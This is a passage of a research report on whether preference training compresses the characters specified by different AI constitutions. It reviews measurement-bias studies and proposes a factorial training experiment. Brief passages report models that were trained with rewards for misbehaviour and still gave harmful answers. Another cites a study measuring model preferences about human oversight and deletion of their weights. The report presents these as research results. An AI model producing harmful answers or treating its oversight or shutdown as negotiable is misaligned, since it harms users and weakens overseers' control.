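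For the institution, that may well be enough. The developer who wrote the agent's constitution also needs to know whether a different text would have produced a different agent. The origin of the agent's views also matters because views from an earlier stage of tuning could vanish when the developer applies the same constitution to a new base model.

Khursheed and colleagues' results give the behavioural view some support. Their three constitutions gave different reasons for the same rules, yet the models behaved similarly after the training that rewarded misbehaviour. This suggests that the reasons a model has learned to give may help little in predicting what it will do. The similarity isn't compression, because the constitutions required the same conduct.

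The character-trained models and the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers at about the same rate but reasoned quite differently, which an observer who checked only the answers would have missed. A definition of character as stable behaviour can cover this difference by counting written reasoning as behaviour, but it still can't settle whether training compresses preferences. If ten models were trained on constitutions that asked for ten different characters and all ended up with the same stable one, every model would meet the definition.

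## Tests that could confirm or refute compression

The questions researchers ask could also make ten models trained on ten different constitutions seem to share a character. Suppose a questionnaire measures caution by how far a model agrees, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "I check the costs before I act". One model is fairly cautious and answers accurately. Another is bold but tends to agree with whatever it reads. Both score 3.5, even though the first is more cautious than the second.

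Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use a simple formula for such answers:

$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta$ is the trait, $b$ is the response bias (a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the statement) and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The sign $k$ is 1 for ordinary statements and −1 for reversed ones, such as "I act first and worry later". The cautious model in the example has $\theta = 3.5$ and $b = 0$, and the bold one has $\theta = 2.5$ and $b = 1$. Reversed statements distinguish them, because the cautious model scores 2.5 and the bold one 4.5. Subtracting a model's reversed score from its ordinary score and halving the result gives its trait relative to the midpoint, which is +0.5 for the cautious model and −0.5 for the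 bold one.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 chat models. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Five models gave the same number for every statement. At those rates, a questionnaire without reversed statements would overstate the variance in traits between models by a factor of five to ten.

The biases ran in both directions, so they mostly exaggerated the differences between the models' traits. Similar biases could lead a study of constitutions to report a large retained share even when the constitutions had little effect. The inventory was written for people, though, and items such as "I like to go to parties" may not measure anything in a language model. Meyer and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show whether preference optimisation caused the biases.

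### Five ways of asking about the same outcome

Hung's August 2026 study shows how much the form of a question matters. It tested eight models on 15 outcomes in five formats. In one format, the model was asked to choose between two outcomes, and in another, to predict that choice. In two more, it was offered points with a penalty attached, and the penalty was raised, in numbers or in words, until the model stopped collecting points. In the last, it was asked for an exchange rate between outcomes.

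Similar formats gave similar rankings of the outcomes. Rankings from direct choices correlated at 0.99 with those from predictions of the choice, and rankings from the two cost scales correlated at 0.86. But the rankings from direct choices correlated at 0.01 with those from the numerical cost scale and at −0.29 with those from the verbal one. Hung had to write part of the verbal scale himself and couldn't completely rule out having reversed it by mistake. A reversal would explain the negative correlation but not the one near zero.

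The five models in the main analysis had the following sources of variance:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Preferences common to all models in every format | 17.9% |
| Preferences common to all models in one format | 29.7% |
| Differences between models that hold in every format | 2.7% |
| Differences between models that depend on the format | 18.6% |
| Variation when the same question is repeated | 31.1% |

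Hung's headline figure of 87.6% compares only the two kinds of difference between models. The preferences the models share matter just as much for compression. A researcher who used a single format would find a shared profile, but about 62% of its variance would come from the format. The remaining shared preferences are still much larger than the lasting differences between models. These five models seem to agree about the outcomes to some extent, although the study can't show why.

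Repeating each format more often would make a model's measured profile only slightly more reproducible. Hung estimated how well a new set of formats and repeats would reproduce the profile, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.348 for five formats with five repeats each. Increasing the repeats to ten would raise it to 0.378, while increasing the formats to ten would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. Some preferences were easier to measure than others, with an estimate of 0.894 for human oversight alone and zero for the deletion of a model's weights.

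Hung also compared Llama 3.1 70B with Hermes, a model that another developer had trained from the same base weights. Their profiles correlated at only 0.05, while Llama's and DeepSeek's correlated at 0.60. Hermes's profile may be mostly noise, which weakens this apparently strong evidence against a persona inherited from the base model. Hermes gave scorable answers to only 37.1% of calls, and nearly a third of its responses ran into the length limit. Its correlation with every other model was no higher than 0.26, as we would expect if its profile were mostly noise. With only 15 outcomes, the 95% interval around 0.05 would run from about −0.47 to 0.55 even if Hermes had answered everything. Hung accepts that the comparison does not establish where the preferences came from.

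### The task around the question

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, models chose between the same options both with no stated task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. On questions such as which of two countries has the more interesting culture, preferences changed significantly in 37% of the comparisons between two contexts. For Llama 3.3 70B, the model used for the control tests, changing the context also led to a significant change in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the prompt did so in 10% and changing the temperature in 5%.

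Relative to its own average, each of the five models favoured richer countries more when the prompt gave no task and poorer countries more when the prompt asked for a video script. A researcher who used only prompts without a task would therefore find a common lean that came partly from the prompt. There is no reason to treat responses to such prompts as showing the model's true state, because the absence of a task is just another context.

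In a second experiment, the models' rankings of 50 outcomes were much more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Most of the ranking was easy because the outcomes ranged from nuclear war to receiving one dollar. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the sum of money that a model treated as equal to a human life typically varied by a factor of 1.89. Hung's rankings probably agreed so much less because his outcomes were harder to put in order and he also changed the format.

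Any two competent models will put nuclear war near the bottom of a preference profile. The more easy items like this the profile contains, the more alike the models will look, whether or not their preferences have been compressed. A useful profile therefore consists mainly of choices that different constitutions would settle differently.

### Agreement between finished models

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports very high agreement between ten models from nine developers. The models repeatedly chose the morally better of two people, each described by two past acts, and the researchers turned each model's choices into ratings of 160 such people. The average correlation between two models' ratings was 0.939, and the lowest was 0.904.

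Many of the comparisons were easy because the acts ranged from extreme wrongdoing to self-sacrifice, so a correlation that high doesn't necessarily mean that the ten products share one persona. Human participants agreed with the models on 91.2% of choices in which one person was clearly better. The models' ratings of single acts, added up for each person, already had an average correlation of 0.911. When the researchers removed what each model's own single-act ratings predicted, the correlation fell to 0.565.

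Five harder comparisons are closer to evidence of a single default. Each compared a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong to a person with two minor virtues. The 25 human participants were divided, with majorities of 56% to 72%, while all ten models ranked the majority's choice higher every time. Majority amplification would produce this result, but it would also occur if each model only slightly favoured the majority's choice, since a ranking doesn't show how strong a preference is.

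We can't attribute any of this agreement to preference optimisation without measuring the same models before it. If the base models' ratings already had a correlation of 0.93, preference training added almost nothing. If their correlation was 0.4, post-training made the models more alike, but the cause could have been SFT or answers copied from the same teachers. Zhang and colleagues tested no base models. They tested the older Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose average correlation with the ten models was lower (0.772), but its developer had also trained it on preferences.

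Pretraining can contribute too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) taught some models a constitution from the first token of pretraining. These models' value priorities overlapped with those of six flagship models more than chance would predict. The study's other training methods did not produce above-chance overlap.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) made a comparison missing from studies of finished models by measuring the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout post-training. SFT on real chat conversations raised the probability that the 3-billion-parameter Llama would be neutral about immigration by 38 percentage points. In a later test, DPO on a popular preference dataset changed the probability of any stance on abortion, immigration or climate change by at most 13 points. The preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually expressed much the same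 values, so they provided little signal for changing the models' stances. Preference training did change stances when it used pairs built to differ clearly in values.

### Correcting for noise

Noise can make two models look less alike than they are. The reliability of a score is the proportion of its variance that would reappear if researchers repeated the measurement, for instance after training again with a new random seed. If two profiles have a true correlation $r^*$ and reliabilities $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$, and their errors are independent, the correlation that researchers observe is on average about

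$$r_{\text{obs}} = r^*\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

If two persona profiles have a true correlation of 0.9 but are measured with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation would be 0.9 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.49, so two nearly identical personas would look only moderately similar. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that a measure's observed correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, which is 0.71 for a profile with a reliability of 0.5.

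Dividing 0.49 by √0.30 recovers the true value of 0.9, but only if the reliabilities are accurate. If a small study estimated them at 0.1 and 0.2, the corrected correlation would be about 3.5, which is impossible. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) applied the standard correction to two measures of how hard images are to classify and got correlations above 1 or below −1 in 70 of 100 image categories. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero. They also found that two scores from the same training run shared some of its random errors, which raises the observed correlation. Researchers should therefore compare scores from separate runs.

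Noise distorts the retained share as well, because random differences between models add to their variance. Sampling errors in the target profiles add to the variance the models are meant to match. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) dealt with this for survey data by splitting the respondents in half and keeping only the variation between societies that appeared in both halves. About a fifth of the original variance turned out to be sampling noise. The same idea works for trained models if each constitution has two independent training runs:

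$$R_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(m^{(1)}, m^{(2)})}{\operatorname{Cov}(t^{(1)}, t^{(2)})}$$

Here $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are the models' scores in the two runs, and $t^{(1)}$ and $t^{(2)}$ are two independent estimates of the targets. Suppose three models score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for boldness in the first run. If they get the same scores in the second run, the covariance between the runs equals the variance of the first run's scores, 0.0067. If they score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 instead, the covariance is −0.0067, and there is no evidence that the constitutions had a lasting effect.

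### What each explanation predicts

A shared profile could have at least three causes: majority amplification, a pull towards an inherited persona, or an artefact of the test. The table compares the results expected if each of these, or faithful learning, operated alone.

| Hypothesis | Retained share | Reversing a constitution | Changing the starting model | Mixture proportions | Agreement between instruments |
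|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Faithful learning** | Near 1 | Profile reverses | Little effect | Scores follow the proportions | High |
| **Majority amplification** | Near 0 if the majorities agree, above 1 if they differ | Profile reverses and becomes more extreme | Little effect, except near an even split | Sharp change around 50% | High |
| **Pull towards one inherited persona** | Well below 1 | Small shift around the same default | Default moves with the starting model | Shallow slope | High |
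| **Artefact of the test** | Depends on the instrument | Reverses in some formats only | Depends on each model's response bias | Different curves in different formats | Low |

The inherited pull has a simple mathematical form. Let $h$ be the starting model's score, $t$ the constitution's target and $w$ the proportion of the distance between them that training covers:

$$m = h + w(t - h)$$

If every constitution has the same $w$, the retained share is $w^2$. Two opposed constitutions, with targets of $t$ and $-t$, are enough to solve for $w$ and $h$, because the two trained models' scores differ by $2wt$ and average $(1-w)h$. In the boldness example, targets of 0.8 and −0.8 produced scores of 0.5 and 0.3, so $w$ is 0.125 and $h$ is about 0.46. A starting model as cautious as this one is bold, with $h = -0.46$, would produce scores of −0.3 and −0.5. If the scores instead stayed at 0.5 and 0.3,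 the pull would have to come from something other than the starting model, such as the teacher or the test.

Real training may combine an inherited pull with amplification, as DPO did in the OpinionQA experiments by Liu and colleagues. The mixture that brings a model to neutral measures the inherited pull, and the steepness of the curve around that point measures amplification. A test with only one mixture can't separate the two effects.

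### A proposed experiment

This report proposes an experiment that would train separate models on opposed constitutions and vary everything else that could make the models alike.

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Constitutions | Four opposed pairs |
| Starting models | Two model families, each as a base model and as its developer's tuned assistant |
| Training method | SFT and DPO on the same data |
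| Teachers | Three models from different developers |
| Random seeds | Three |

Testing every combination would take 576 training runs. That is feasible with small models, since Liu, Bhatia and colleagues carried out about 460 in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026). They trained four base models on each of 66 values with SFT, and on each of 49 of those values with DPO, then measured how each run affected the other values. Each dataset promotes a single value, so the experiments don't test what happens when constitutions conflict.

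The two constitutions in a pair should have the same length and structure and differ only in one reversed priority. Three pairs could set caution against boldness, bluntness against tact, and loyalty against impartiality. The fourth should concern an arbitrary preference that no starting model is likely to already have, such as one for a particular country's cheeses. If training can't instil that preference, it is too weak to test the other priorities.

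Before any training, two groups of people read each constitution and answer the test as they think a faithful follower would. Their answers set the targets, on the same scale used to measure the models. The teachers then answer every training prompt under both constitutions in a pair. For the sister with the bakery, one answer might ask about her savings and the other encourage her to start. DPO trains the cautious model to prefer the first answer and the bold model to prefer the second, so both models train on the same text with the labels reversed. SFT uses only the preferred answers. This gives each pair a clear difference in values, which Bhatia and colleagues found missing from ordinary preference data.

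The researchers should also score the teachers' answers, because some differences may disappear before the student learns anything. If 80% of the variance between the constitutions remains in the answers, and 25% of that remains in the trained models, then 20% remains overall, but only the second loss happens during training. Many developers instead have a judge choose between existing answers. Researchers can check that method without training any models by counting how often two opposed constitutions lead to the same label.

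Using several teachers matters because students can pick up a teacher's opinions, as they did in the OpinionQA experiments. The judges should come from other developers, so that none rates answers written in its own style, and people should check a sample of the judges' ratings.

Base models need some SFT before they can answer questions, but this training must not teach them the values under test. The 2026 study of 66 values therefore removed every example relevant to those values from a general dataset, leaving 19,748 examples. The study also found that different models represented the relationships between values in very similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.84. Two model families may therefore start with much the same persona, so switching between them would reveal little. To guard against this, researchers could first train extra copies of one starting model to lean strongly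 towards caution or boldness, then check how much of each lean remained at the end.

A pooled arm tests for a single default. For each of two of the opposed pairs, it mixes data from both sides, with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% coming from one side. This adds 240 runs, using one teacher and the same starting models, methods and seeds. In another version, each training prompt names the constitution behind the preferred answer, to test whether the models stay steerable.

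The final test should include forced choices in both orders, agreement with ordinary and reversed statements, open-ended advice, and decisions about dividing a budget. It should ask these questions both on their own and as part of ordinary work, such as writing an article. Opposed constitutions should create larger differences than those between Hung's models, so the test may not need 38 formats. A small pilot could estimate how many it needs.

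### Dividing up the variance

Li and Ni distinguish conditions that researchers should average over from those they should report separately. Results should be averaged over seeds, teachers and judges, because a claim about constitutions is meant to hold whichever seed, teacher or judge a developer uses. SFT and DPO need separate results, because an average could hide compression that occurred in only one of them. In a similar case from Li and Ni, Qwen2 1.5B scored 3.8 points below Llama 3.2 3B on a science test when the prompt contained no worked examples, but 16.6 points above it when the prompt contained two. The average put Qwen2 ahead by 6.4 points and hid the reversal.

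The variance within each method has several sources. In this invented example, the targets have a variance of 1:

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | 0.20 | Differences that appear whatever else changes |
| Starting model | 0.30 | A lean inherited by every model trained from it |
| Teacher | 0.10 | Habits that all of a teacher's students share |
| Constitution and starting model together | 0.05 | Constitutions that affect some starting models more than others |
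| Constitution and teacher together | 0.05 | Differences that only some teachers convey |
| Constitution and question format together | 0.15 | Differences that only some formats detect |
| Training seed | 0.05 | Chance differences between runs |
| Repeated answers | 0.10 | Chance differences between answers |

The retained share is 20%, because only the first 0.20 is a reliable effect of the constitutions. A simpler study, with one starting model, one teacher, one format and one run per constitution, would report 60%, because it would count chance variation and the peculiarities of its set-up as differences between constitutions.

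Covariances can separate these sources. If two sets of trained models cover the same constitutions but differ in starting model, teacher, seed, judge and question format, the covariance between their scores across constitutions estimates the 0.20. If the two sets instead share a starting model, the covariance rises to 0.25, and the extra 0.05 is the joint effect of constitution and starting model. Repeating this for each factor gives the other joint effects. The calculation must use the original scores, because standardising them would remove the differences in strength that the retained share measures. Hung standardised his scores, which was reasonable because his formats had different units.

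A retained difference may still be the wrong one. A constitution that asks for sarcasm might make a model sound malicious, for example. Let $w$ now be the slope of the models' scores against their targets, which is the same $w$ as before in the case of a uniform pull. The retained share then splits into two parts:

$$R = w^2 + \frac{\text{variance unrelated to the targets}}{\operatorname{Var}(t)}$$

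If $R$ is 0.20 and $w$ is 0.3, only 0.09 of the retained share reflects what the constitutions asked for.

### Which results would settle the question

Researchers would have to choose their thresholds before training. A reasonable standard for strong compression is a corrected retained share whose whole 95% interval lies below 0.25, meaning the models cover less than half of the intended distance. To count as evidence of compression during training, the result should hold across question formats and teachers, and the teachers' answers must have kept most of the difference between constitutions. To attribute the compression to preference optimisation in particular, researchers would also need to find that SFT on the same data retained clearly more of that difference.

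If models finish near the same profile whatever model they started from, including starting models with a deliberately planted lean, that would be the best evidence for the strong claim that preference optimisation leads to one persona. If the profile changes with the starting model, training has mostly preserved what was already there. If it changes with the teacher, the students have copied the teacher they share.

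The result would count against compression if the whole interval for the retained share lay above 0.5 and models trained on opposed constitutions ended up on opposite sides of neutral from every starting point. Even then, the pooled models might give the majority's answer nearly every time. That would confirm amplification and a single default, but the separately trained models would still show that different preferences can produce different characters. A retained share between 0.25 and 0.5 would mean partial compression, and reporting the share would be more informative than a yes-or-no verdict.

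Several results would decide nothing:

- The models trained on opposed constitutions are alike, but so were the teachers' answers.
- Training fails to instil the arbitrary preference, so it was probably too weak to change the others.
- The retained share is low in one question format and high in another.
- Scores from repeated runs barely agree, which leaves the correction for noise unusable.
- Many models give answers that nobody can score, as Hermes did.
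- DPO retains less than SFT after fewer passes through the data, so the amount of training could explain the gap.
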